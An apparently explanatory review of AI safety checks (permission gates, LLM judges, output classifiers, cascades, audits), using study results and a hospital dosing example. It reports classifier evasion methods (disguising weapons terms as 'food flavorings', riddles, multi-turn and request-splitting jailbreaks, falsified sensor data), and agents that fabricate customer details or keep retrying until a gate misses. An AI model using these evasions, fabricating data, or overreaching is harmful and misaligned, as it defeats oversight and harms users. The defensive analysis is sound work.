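Escalation helps only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the gate stopped 89% of them. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests stopped only about 5%. The testers were working on artificial projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were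 at risk.

Results depend heavily on the test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with deliberately ambiguous permissions, in which the gate missed 81% of overreaching actions. Some of these never reached the judge, but the judge still missed 70% of overreaching actions of the types it checks.

In another test, Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, tried 72 planted-instruction attacks ten times each on several coding agents. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded without a gate and 5.83% with OpenAI's own gate. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without any gate, so the gate had little left to prevent.

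### Retrospective audits

An audit doesn't slow the system down, and it can use evidence that didn't exist at the time of the action. For example, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. A language model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

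Auditors' findings can improve the checks that run earlier. Anthropic built its set of 52 real cases from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. Yu and colleagues tested new rules before enforcing them by replaying logged conversations and noting which calls each rule would have stopped. One rule was clearly wrong because it would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in tasks that the agent had completed successfully.

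### The dorvane order at three checks

On Monday, the dosing assistant orders 500 mg of dorvane three times a day, starting Tuesday morning. A validator that checks only the order's format accepts it, because every field is filled in correctly. If the hospital has added the drug's maximum daily dose as a rule, the validator calculates a total of 1,500 mg a day, which is over the maximum, and blocks the order.

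A judge can also check the sentence written for the doctor against the guideline. If the sentence wrongly states that the new dose is within the daily maximum, the judge can flag it as false. But the judge is also a language model, and it could miss the daily total just as the assistant did.

A pharmacist who audits Monday's orders at noon on Tuesday finds this order after the patient has taken her first 500 mg. The evening dose would take her over the ceiling, but the pharmacist can still cancel it. If the audit took place on Wednesday instead, she would already have taken 1,500 mg.

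Other orders would give each check a different advantage:

| Order | Validator with the ceiling | Judge | Next-day audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "500", with no unit | Stops it | Probably stops it | Finds it if it went through |
| 500 mg three times a day | Stops it | Stops it if it adds up the day | Finds it after the first dose |
| 400 mg three times a day, though a note in the chart records a bad reaction to a similar drug | Passes it | May stop it | Finds it if staff record a reaction |
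| 400 mg three times a day, followed by a reaction that nothing in the chart predicted | Passes it | Passes it | Finds it |

### Effects that nobody can undo

A check has to come before any action whose effects can't be undone, such as leaking a password. An audit afterward can still help when the damage is reversible, for example by leading someone to restore a deleted file from a backup. At Anthropic, a check of this kind stopped an agent that was about to end processes across roughly 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors. A log review the next day would have been too late to prevent the losses.

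An agent may also repeat an irreversible action if it gets no response. For example, if a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, the agent might pay again. In Sankar and colleagues' design, the gate records each approved call before the tool runs, so the gate can refuse a second payment while the outcome of the first is unknown.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Some harm comes from a series of messages, none of which would be worth blocking alone. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) gives the example of a mental-health assistant told to recommend professional help when a user seems at risk of self-harm. If the signs build up slowly over several turns, the assistant may never do so. A filter that reads one reply at a time has the same weakness.

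The check therefore needs a memory. A standard statistical method keeps a running total

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k)

where sₜ is the latest message's risk score and k is a small allowance. Suppose k is 0.2, the single-message filter blocks scores above 0.7, and the running total raises an alarm when it reaches 1. Replies that score 0.4 all pass the filter, but each one adds 0.2 to the total, so the fifth sets off the alarm. Harmless replies that score 0.1 leave the total at zero.

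Ramnauth and colleagues instead use a second model, an "observer", that judges each proposed reply in light of the whole interaction and can filter it, request a new one or redirect the conversation. They have used it for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools. They don't claim a formal guarantee, because the observer has to estimate the user's state and because social norms are hard to turn into tests. A check with a longer memory also doesn't help if the user starts a new conversation that it can't connect to the old one.

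### Approvals that go out of date

A gate can make the right decision and still allow harm if something changes before the action takes effect. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory where a language-model planner decides to restart a conveyor. While the command is on its way, an operator pauses the line to clear a jam. The command is still well formed and approved, but it could now injure the operator.

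Checking again just before release narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the gate usually reads a copy of the factory's state. In the researchers' experiments, this check could miss a pause that came between a few and just over 100 milliseconds after the command was submitted. The reliable solution was to put the last check inside the controller that owns the state. The command includes the version number of the state the planner saw, and the controller executes the command only if that number hasn't changed. This also catches a pause that the operator has since ended, which checking only whether the line is paused would miss.

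The same method would work for an extra dose of dorvane. Suppose the gate approves 300 mg at noon, when the patient's 24-hour total is 900 mg. Before the dispensing cabinet releases that dose, a nurse gives her 300 mg from the ward's stock. If the cabinet still releases the approved dose, her total will reach 1,500 mg. But if the approval is valid only for version 41 of her dose record, and the nurse's entry creates version 42, the cabinet won't release it.

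The version number must cover the right information. If it changed whenever anyone edited any part of the chart, a new telephone number would cancel a valid order. D'Agati and colleagues found that, in the worst case, unrelated updates cancelled every valid command. Limiting the version number to the information that a command relies on fixed the problem in most cases.

### When the check trusts the same bad data

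If someone changes the ceiling on the guideline page to 2,000 mg, the assistant will propose 1,500 mg, and a gate that reads the same page will approve it. The hospital therefore can't treat their agreement as evidence that the page is right.

Xia measured this problem in a simulation of a local grid with 26 solar installations. An operator had limited how much power the installations could export, and an agent asked to raise those limits. A request was unsafe if it would push the voltage at any point on the grid above 105% of its nominal value. The experiment used 1,654 requests, all close to that voltage limit. The gate had no access to the true grid, so it had to estimate the current voltages from reported measurements, predict the effect of the request and test the measurements for signs of bad data.

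The simulated attacker controlled the data that the solar installations sent to the operator and chose false values that were consistent with the other measurements. The largest change in a reported voltage was typically about half a percent. In this part of the experiment, the gate would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests without the attack, but it approved 95% of them when the data was falsified.

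Xia's alternative takes readings from four customers' electricity meters, which the attacker doesn't control, and approves a request only if

y + Δv ≤ 105%

at each of them, where y is the meter's reading and Δv is the predicted rise. Suppose the true voltage is 104.4% and the request would add 1.2 points. False data might lower the estimate to 103.6%, so the ordinary gate predicts 104.8% and approves. A meter that reads 104.3% gives 105.5%, and the request fails. The new gate can also carry out a quarter or half of the request first and see whether the voltages respond as predicted.

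| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with tests for bad data | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with the limit 0.5% lower | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with the limit 1% lower | 22% | 100% |
| Second reading from the solar installations | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Independent meters, used to recalculate the result, plus the trial step | 3% | 22% |

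A stricter limit was a poor substitute for independent evidence. How the gate used that evidence also mattered. When Xia mixed the meter readings into the overall estimate, the false data outweighed them. Mixing let through 32% of the unsafe requests and recalculating let through 8%, with both methods set to reject about the same share of safe requests. The 22% rejection rate for safe requests in the table is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because every safe request lay within 1% of the limit.

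The new gate also had weaknesses. An attacker who knew how it worked could falsify the installations' output so that the gate predicted too small a rise, which let 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia prevented this by calculating the rise from the operator's own commands, after which the best attack got 20% through. Ordinary errors in the records also made the gate less reliable. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong one of the grid's three electrical phases, the gate approved 12% of unsafe requests, partly because the meters' labels came from the same records.

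Xia also put language models in the agent's role, and they did better than expected. Without a gate, three Claude models read the independent meters in 89% to 100% of cases. Under the attack, none of their decisions broke the voltage limit. But when the data included a note that verification wasn't required, two of the three approved unsafe requests. A separate gate stopped those requests because it reads the meters regardless of any such note.

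The study covers one simulated grid, and reading real meters on demand takes minutes. The hospital's equivalent of Xia's meters would be the pharmacists' approved copy of the guideline, as long as nobody who can edit the page can also change that copy.

### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) studies how often an agent still finishes its task when a gate blocks its unsafe actions. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. The agent can look up and change records but must follow the company's written rules. A task counts as successful if the database ends in the correct state.

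The researchers tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B from 2025 and GLM-4-9B from 2024, in three designs. In the simplest design, the model's actions took effect immediately. In the other two, the same model also acted as a planner and as a verifier that approved or rejected each action. One verifier had only general guidance, and the other also had the company's rules. The agent could revise a rejected proposal, but after three rejections in a row the software carried out the last proposal anyway. Running each of the 165 tasks three times with each model and design produced 2,970 conversations.

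The main measure was the safe success rate:

SSR = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

Rᵢ is 1 if task i succeeded, and Vᵢ is 1 if the agent broke a rule at any point. A single violation therefore removes the task from the total. Violations included changing records before checking the customer's identity, acting without the customer's explicit consent, and making up information such as a customer number.

The verifier did best with GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, where it intercepted 94% of rule-breaking actions. But the safe success rate stayed below 5% in most settings. The table compares the simplest design with the verifier that had the company's rules.

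| Model and setting | Successful, no verifier | Successful, verifier | Safe and successful, no verifier | Safe and successful, verifier | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

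The safe success rate was already close to zero without a verifier, so blocking didn't cause the low figures. With a verifier, the rate rose slightly in three of the four settings. The verifier's one clear drawback in the experiment was that it at least doubled the computation.

This is partly because the verifier wasn't set up to stop the most common violation, which was making up information. GPT-OSS-20B did this in 93.7% of the shop conversations. In one, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into an account. The verifier was instructed to always approve searches for a customer's identity, so it would have approved such a search.

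Agents also recovered poorly from rejections. After at least one intervention, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of airline tasks and 17% of shop tasks, and GLM-4-9B completed only 6% of shop tasks. Sah and colleagues attribute this to the models' reasoning, because the agents usually failed to work out a permitted alternative and then stalled or repeated themselves. In the 28 conversations where the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, it gave the same reason all three times. Allowing more than 30 turns didn't help.

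But these agents failed most tasks anyway. Across the designs with a verifier, they succeeded in 21.3% of conversations without rejections or technical errors, and in 18.7% of those with only rejections. Technical errors did more damage, and agents succeeded in just 7.7% of conversations with both rejections and technical errors. When agents did recover, they sometimes did so by rightly giving up. In one case, the verifier blocked a refund that the rules didn't allow, and the agent correctly explained the policy and passed the customer to a person.

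Dantas and colleagues found no independent replication of the verifier tax and rated the certainty of the evidence "very low". Later and related experiments have had mixed results.

*OSGuard* (2026) comes closest to a replication, with agents that operate a computer's ordinary programs. Its guardrail made little difference. The safe success rate stayed at 62.2%, and unsafe completions fell from 37.8% to 33.3%. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe success and halted another unsafe run, but it also halted a run that had been going well.

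Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, found a much larger drop in task success. As they tightened the rules, the share of violations prevented rose from zero to 68.1%, and task success fell from 35.6% to 6.7%. They replayed recorded sequences of tool calls, though, so there was probably no agent to try another approach after a refusal.

Two studies on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, suggest the opposite. Both used exact rules instead of a language model as the verifier. Yu and colleagues' gate cut the share of record-changing calls that broke airline rules from 66.3% to 2.6%, and the agent became significantly better at completing the same task several times in a row. In Sankar and colleagues' study, average task success was 72.7% without checks, 68.9% when the gate only refused a call, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference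 between 72.7% and 70.9% isn't significant. The gate let no forbidden call through, so all the successes with it obeyed the rules it covered.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives a reason why blocking an action can raise task success. If an agent wrongly cancels a booking early on, it may be unable to restore it, and the task then fails whatever the agent does next. A gate that stops the cancellation keeps the task possible. Yu and colleagues report that four handwritten rules in that study raised GPT-4o mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

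A gate can still make agents much less useful if it denies permissions that their tasks need. In a second test by Sankar and colleagues, the agents had permission to read records but not change them. Successful attacks by direct instruction fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

The verifier tax therefore varies. It was small or absent where exact rules left a permitted way to finish that the agent could find. No study in this group tested the strongest models of 2026, which may recover better.

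### How blocking changes what the agent does next

Developers often measure a gate's errors on recorded actions. Ray shows why those figures may not hold once the gate is switched on. A recording contains what the agent did when nobody stopped it, but the agent may act differently after a refusal.

Suppose a gate misses 10% of harmful actions and an agent proposes one. If the agent gives up after a refusal, the chance of harm is 10%. If it keeps proposing new harmful actions, and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in H attempts is

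R = 1 − (1 − β)ᴴ

where β is the miss rate. With ten attempts, R is 65%. The gate has the same miss rate in both cases, and the recordings made without it could be identical. Ray proves that recordings and error rates alone therefore can't always reveal how safe the combined system will be.

This is a reason to limit retries. With Anthropic's miss rate of 17%, an agent that proposed three harmful actions in a row would get at least one through 43% of the time, again assuming independence. An agent that repeats nearly the same command will probably get the same verdict each time, which lowers the risk, but one that varies its approach may find a version that the judge accepts.

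Ray also ran an agent on the same tasks with and without a gate, while attackers planted instructions in the material it read. Across 949 runs, a strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and left 30 successful attacks. In a further comparison of 389 matched pairs of runs with and without the lenient gate, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Some of those 22 may be due to chance if the agent's behaviour varies from run to run, but a count of blocked actions would not have included them.

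Ray recommends that developers run the same tasks with the gate on and off, and report whether the agent can see that the gate has blocked it. Replaying old conversations, as Yu and colleagues do, can reveal a rule that blocks legitimate work, but only a live run can show what the agent tries after it is blocked.

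## What each position can detect, and what combining positions adds

A check on the doctor's request and a check on the finished dorvane order can differ in accuracy even when they use the same model, because they are based on different evidence.

### Reading the question, the answer or both

Suppose an input check has to identify which of the month's 1,000 requests will lead to the 20 harmful orders, and its best clue is that the patient is already close to the ceiling. That is true of 200 requests, 16 of which lead to harmful orders. If the check stops all 200, it misses 4 of the 20 harmful orders (20%) and stops 184 of the 980 harmless ones (19%). A check that also reads the proposed order can let through any of the 200 whose order doesn't exceed 1,200 mg. If all 16 harmful orders exceed 1,200 mg and none of the 184 harmless ones do, the miss rate is still 20%, but the false-alarm rate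 is zero.

Ray's second theorem makes this general. Let roc(β) be the lowest false-alarm rate that any decision rule can reach with the evidence it has, if its miss rate may be no higher than β. Then

roc(β) with prompt and answer ≤ roc(β) with the prompt alone, for every β

A check that sees both the prompt and the answer never has to do worse than one that sees only the prompt, because it can ignore the answer and make the same decisions. This is an example of the statistician David Blackwell's ordering of evidence. One body of evidence is at least as good as another if you can produce the second from the first by deleting parts of it or adding noise, and here you can produce the prompt alone by deleting the answer.

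"At least as good" can mean "equally good". If the doctor has named the wrong patient, for example, reading the dose may not help. The theorem assumes that both checks use their evidence as well as possible, and that blocking one action doesn't change what the agent proposes next.

A check that reads only the answer gets no such guarantee, because nobody can recover the prompt from the answer. For example, a check that can't see the patient's chart could pass an order for 400 mg three times a day, even though the chart records a bad reaction to a similar drug. How much the answer matters also depends on what the check is looking for. The answer is the main evidence when checking for harmful output. When checking whether the user means harm, an answer that the model wrote from the prompt alone adds no new facts about the user. It can still help in practice, because the model may have decoded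 a disguised request that the check couldn't.

Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers got past Anthropic's older output classifier, which read only the answer, by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings" or reply in riddles. Such disguises can make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a hard science test, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the reply. The difference between the two attacks' scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's capability less.

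Evidence also helps only if the check can use it. Ray showed language models 123 pairs of tool calls. Within each pair, the action and the instruction behind it were worded identically, but one instruction came from the user and the other from an untrusted tool result. A check that read only the action could do no better than chance. When the models could also see where the instruction came from, a judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1% for a judge with 3 billion parameters and stayed at 50% for one with 0.5 billion.

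### Evidence that does not exist yet

An early check can't use sensor readings that haven't been taken yet. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) base an argument on this limit in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. Before an agent observes its surroundings, software can compare its plan with the user's instructions and the rules. Once sensor data arrive, software can test whether the agent is certified to act in the current conditions. Software can test speeds, forces and distances only while the agent is moving.

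In one example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m. and to bring water if anyone needs it. A check on the plan can reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. It can't detect that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, that someone has moved the furniture in Room 18, or that a resident is about to step into the corridor.

Bensalem and colleagues conclude that safe agents need three separately certified layers. Their point about timing is hard to dispute, but their case for three layers is weaker. They count a single component that checks properly at all three moments as three layers, which makes the claim partly true by definition. They also cite a benchmark on which 16 agents scored 68.4% for safe content and 30.4% for safe behaviour. This fits their argument, though they accept that the failures may have several causes.

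In this scheme, later checks can use all the evidence available to earlier ones, so by Ray's theorem an ideal final check could match the accuracy of all the earlier ones. Earlier checks are still useful because they leave more options. For example, software that rejects a robot's plan before the robot sets off doesn't have to find a safe place for it to stop.

### The same detector on inputs and on outputs

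In their survey of jailbreak guardrails, Wang and colleagues tested three detectors as input checks, which read the prompt, and as output checks, which read the prompt and the answer. They ran nine kinds of attack against two open models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and the older Vicuna (13 billion). An attack succeeded if it got past both the detector and the model, and GPT-4o gave the resulting answer the highest score on a five-point harm scale.

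| Detector | Position | Attacks that succeeded, Llama 3 | Attacks that succeeded, Vicuna | "Pass guardrail rate", Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% | 64.9% | – |
| Llama Guard | Input | 22.7% | 50.6% | 70.4% |
| Llama Guard | Output | 22.5% | 50.3% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard | Input | 14.3% | 18.5% | 35.2% |
| WildGuard | Output | 15.8% | 22.5% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | Input | 13.5% | 15.6% | 28.0% |
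| GuardReasoner | Output | 14.1% | 19.2% | 14.1% |

On Llama 3, moving a detector from input to output changed the average success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points, far less than switching to a different detector did.

The pass guardrail rates in the last column aren't directly comparable between input and output checks, because they treat refusals differently. For an input check, the rate counts every attack prompt that the detector allows, including prompts that the model then refuses. For an output check, a refused attack doesn't count as a pass, because there is no harmful answer to miss. The large advantage that output checks seem to have is therefore partly due to the model's own refusals.

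Llama Guard's pass rates on 315 harmful requests in Bengali can be misleading. Its input version passed 95.2% of the requests and its output version passed 4.1%, but Llama 3 gave harmful answers to only 4.4% with no detector. The output check therefore reduced the number of successful attacks from 14 to 13.

The output versions did raise fewer false alarms. WildGuard wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless requests that sound dangerous when it checked inputs, and fewer than 5% when it checked outputs. It also let through slightly more attacks when it checked outputs, so the two versions made different trade-offs between misses and false alarms. To learn which position is more accurate, a researcher would have to set both versions to the same false-alarm rate and compare their misses. The output versions also added more delay because they had to wait for an answer.

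The averages hide large differences between attacks. DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, succeeded 33% of the time on Vicuna against WildGuard's input version and 9% against its output version. The other two detectors also did better on outputs. The pattern was reversed for LLM-Fuzzer, which keeps rewriting known jailbreak prompts until one works. It succeeded 1% of the time against WildGuard on inputs and 41% on outputs, though it adapts to its target, so the two versions didn't face identical prompts. Neither position helped against X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack that succeeded at least 91% of the time against all six detector versions on Llama 3.

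Vicuna dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, and newer models refuse different requests and write different answers. More recent experiments on Claude models mostly test combinations of positions. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from people attacking their early system, and found that adding the output classifier to the input classifier cut the share of successful attacks from 2% to 0.5%. Their output classifiers also did better than their input classifiers on kinds of attack missing from the training data, which would make sense if a new disguise changes the question more than the answer.

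### When harmless documents change the verdict

Real checks often get worse when they are given more to read, although by Ray's theorem an ideal check never should. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a check also reads the documents that software has fetched for the model. Five guard models judged 6,795 harmful requests, each with and without the five most relevant Wikipedia passages. In the output test, the guard models judged answers from eight language models in the same way, so only the text around each answer changed.

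| | Input checks | Output checks |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that flipped, average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guard models | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Flips from a right verdict to a wrong one | 72% | 64% |

The 64% comes from only 150 flips that the researchers labelled by hand. The table also can't show which position is more accurate, because a flip rate measures consistency, and a check that always gave the same wrong verdict would have a flip rate of zero.

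A guard model that was stable in one position could be unstable in the other. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the second most stable of the five models as an input check but the least stable as an output check, where about 15% of its verdicts flipped. Llama Guard 4's verdicts flipped most often on inputs, but it was the most stable of the three Llama Guard models on outputs. An operator who tests a guard model on prompts therefore can't assume it will behave the same way on answers.

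One passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and adding more made little difference. Relevant passages tended to cause more flips than random ones, at least for output checks. Neither telling the models about the added context nor having them reason for longer helped much.

In the hospital, a page about dorvane could make a check less reliable even if it were entirely true. The software could leave the page out and give the check only the doctor's request and the proposed order. The check could not then detect an instruction planted in the page, so the hospital would need a separate check for that.

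### How much a second check helps

Suppose the hospital's input check misses 20% of harmful cases and its output check misses 15%. The software stops a case if either check flags it, so harm gets through only if both miss. If the misses are independent, that happens in

0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03

or 3% of harmful cases. If the input check also misses everything that the output check misses, the combined miss rate is 15%, and the input check has added nothing. At the other extreme, the two checks never miss the same case and the combined rate is zero. The separate miss rates alone can't tell the hospital where in this range its system lies.

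Combining checks can increase false alarms. If one check wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases and the other 4%, the pair flags 8.8% when their errors are independent and 9% when they never overlap. When the errors overlap completely, the rate is 5%, the same as the worse check's alone.

The 3% figure is usually too low because some cases are hard for every check. If half the harmful cases are crude and half are well disguised, the input check might miss 2% of the crude ones and 38% of the disguised ones, averaging 20%. The output check might miss 2% and 28%, averaging 15%. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both checks miss 0.04% of the crude cases and 10.6% of the disguised ones, or 5.3% overall. Attackers raise this rate further by searching until they find a case that gets past both checks.

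Checks that share a model or a source of data are also likely to fail together. Bensalem and colleagues point out that even different language models share much of their training data. Ray's theorem shows that no combination of checks can do better than the best possible rule for their combined evidence. A third judge that reads the same prompt may bring a system closer to that limit, but raising the limit requires new evidence.

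The sums change if each layer guards against a different hazard, as in the robot example. The robot is then safe only if every layer works. If the layers succeed 99%, 98% and 97% of the time, the chance that all three do is at least

0.99 + 0.98 + 0.97 − 2 = 0.94

and at most 97%. It reaches 97% when the failures coincide as much as possible, because fewer runs then contain any failure. Overlapping failures are therefore bad news for a pair of backups but good news for layers with separate jobs.

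### When harm is rare

Most chat services get a far smaller share of harmful requests than the hospital's 2%. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, or 100 in a million. As before, the input check misses 20% of harmful requests and the output check misses 15%, but now each flags only 1% of harmless requests. The table assumes their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful requests stopped, of 100 | Harmless requests stopped, of 999,900 | Share of stops that are justified |
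|---|---|---|---|
| Input check alone | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Output check alone | 85 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| Stop if either flags | 97 | 19,898 | 0.5% |
| Stop only if both flag | 68 | 100 | 40% |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, more than 99 of every 100 stops are mistakes. Adding a second check that can stop requests by itself catches 12 more harmful requests than the output check alone, but it also stops nearly 10,000 more harmless ones. Requiring both checks to agree removes almost all the false alarms but lets 32 harmful requests through. If the checks tend to be wrong about the same harmless requests, requiring agreement removes fewer false alarms than the table shows.

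### Cascades

A cascade applies the "both must flag" rule in sequence. A check that uses little compute screens everything, and a stronger one runs only on what the first flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system by Viola and Jones for finding objects in images, whose first step quickly rejected most candidates with little computation. Some designs for monitoring language models add a person as the last and most expensive stage.

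The average cost per request is

c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks and f is the share of traffic that the first one passes on. If the first check costs a third as much as the second and passes on 10%, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the strong check on everything.

The weakness of a cascade is that the second check runs only on cases the first one flags, so it can't catch what the first one missed. If the first misses 2% of harmful cases and the second would miss 15% on its own, the cascade misses between 15% and 17%. Engineers therefore set the first check to flag even doubtful cases, since a false alarm there only adds some computation. The two-stage gate for Claude Code works this way, and its second stage removed most of the false alarms but added misses.

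According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage identifies sensitive topics, such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. A topic filter is simple to build, but it has to detect the topic even when an attacker has disguised it.

Cascades would matter less if strong checks became fast. In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) describe a chip for small models that would let a guard model finish a check in a millisecond or less. That figure is their own company's estimate, and the chip hasn't been made yet.

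### Constitutional Classifiers, from a pair to a cascade

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were an input classifier that could block the prompt and a streaming output classifier that could stop the reply. Sharma and colleagues trained the output classifier to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer would be harmful. Because it read only the answer, it couldn't interpret a private code that the user had set up in the prompt, so the researchers also trained the input classifier to block prompts that tried to establish one.

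They invited outsiders to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that would work on nearly all of ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the attempt. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. One report seemed to show such a success, but the output classifier had flagged the text correctly, and an error in the program that was supposed to act on the flag had released up to 128 tokens afterward.

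The prototype was far too strict for ordinary use. A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, stopped 95% of attacks of types that were not in its training data, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, so the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

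Cunningham and colleagues then compared their own implementation of this pair with three newer designs. All three use an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They count an attack as a serious weakness if it gets more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
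|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe as the first stage | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute figures are relative to the older pair of classifiers, not to the language model they protect. In the two-classifier cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute per input as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic, so it used 77% of the total. Newer models and better engineering also contributed to the saving.

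The last design replaces the first stage with a probe, which reads the model's internal activity with almost no extra computation. On one open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which reduced average computation to about 5.5% of the second-stage classifier's and an eighth of the previous cascade's.

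The probe also contributes to the final decision. For traffic that reaches the second stage, the software combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A request that the classifier scores low can therefore still be stopped if the probe scores it high. This works because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and took less compute. The researchers chose the weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, which inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier.

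The evidence that the newer designs are harder to break is moderately good. Attackers found 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts on these designs combined, compared with about 19 expected at the older pair's rate. But the protected models weren't the same in every test, and Anthropic changed some of the questions and rewards. Using considerable effort and automated tools, expert testers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade. Nobody in the programme found one in about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final design.

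The cascade accounts for only part of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, because Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older pair already refused only 0.073% of requests. The final design also refuses slightly more than the two before it. A rate of 0.05% amounts to 500 refusals per million requests. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the classifiers caught them all, 400 of those 500 refusals would be false alarms.

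## How common output monitoring is in deployed systems

Many deployed AI systems check their outputs, but nobody appears to have published a count showing that this is the most common choice. A count would require listing systems in service, finding out where their operators check them, and deciding whether to count the checks or the conversations they cover. For example, a service might screen every prompt with a small classifier and have staff review one conversation in a thousand afterwards. It would have one check before the AI's reasoning and one after, but the first would cover a thousand times as many conversations.

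*Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It concludes that developers rely more on "post-deployment mitigations" than on keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. Those mitigations include input filters, so this isn't evidence that output monitoring is more common than input monitoring. The paper describes detection on both inputs and outputs, usually in several layers, but gives no numbers. It covers methods that members were still researching as well as those in use.

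### Counts of published methods

The nearest thing to a count comes from surveys of research. In their survey of jailbreak guardrails, Wang and colleagues classify 45 methods by where they act. Adding up their entries gives these totals:

| Where the method checks | Methods |
|---|---|
| Input only | 15 |
| Input and output | 14 or 15 |
| Output only | 5 or 6 |
| The model's internal processing | 10 |

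The ranges allow for one method, Active Monitoring, that is hard to classify. Depending on where it is placed, 29 or 30 methods check inputs, and 20 check outputs either way. Methods that check only outputs are the smallest group.

Some output methods also depend on changing the input. SmoothLLM, for example, makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters characters in each and has the model answer them all. It then takes a vote on whether the answers show a successful attack. The method works because small changes to the prompt tend to break a machine-made attack string. SmoothLLM still counts as an output check because it judges the answers.

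The survey's focus on jailbreaks also favours input checks, because a jailbreak arrives in the prompt and researchers have an obvious reason to look for it there. A survey of methods for catching false medical statements would probably include more output checks, because a false statement often first appears in the answer.

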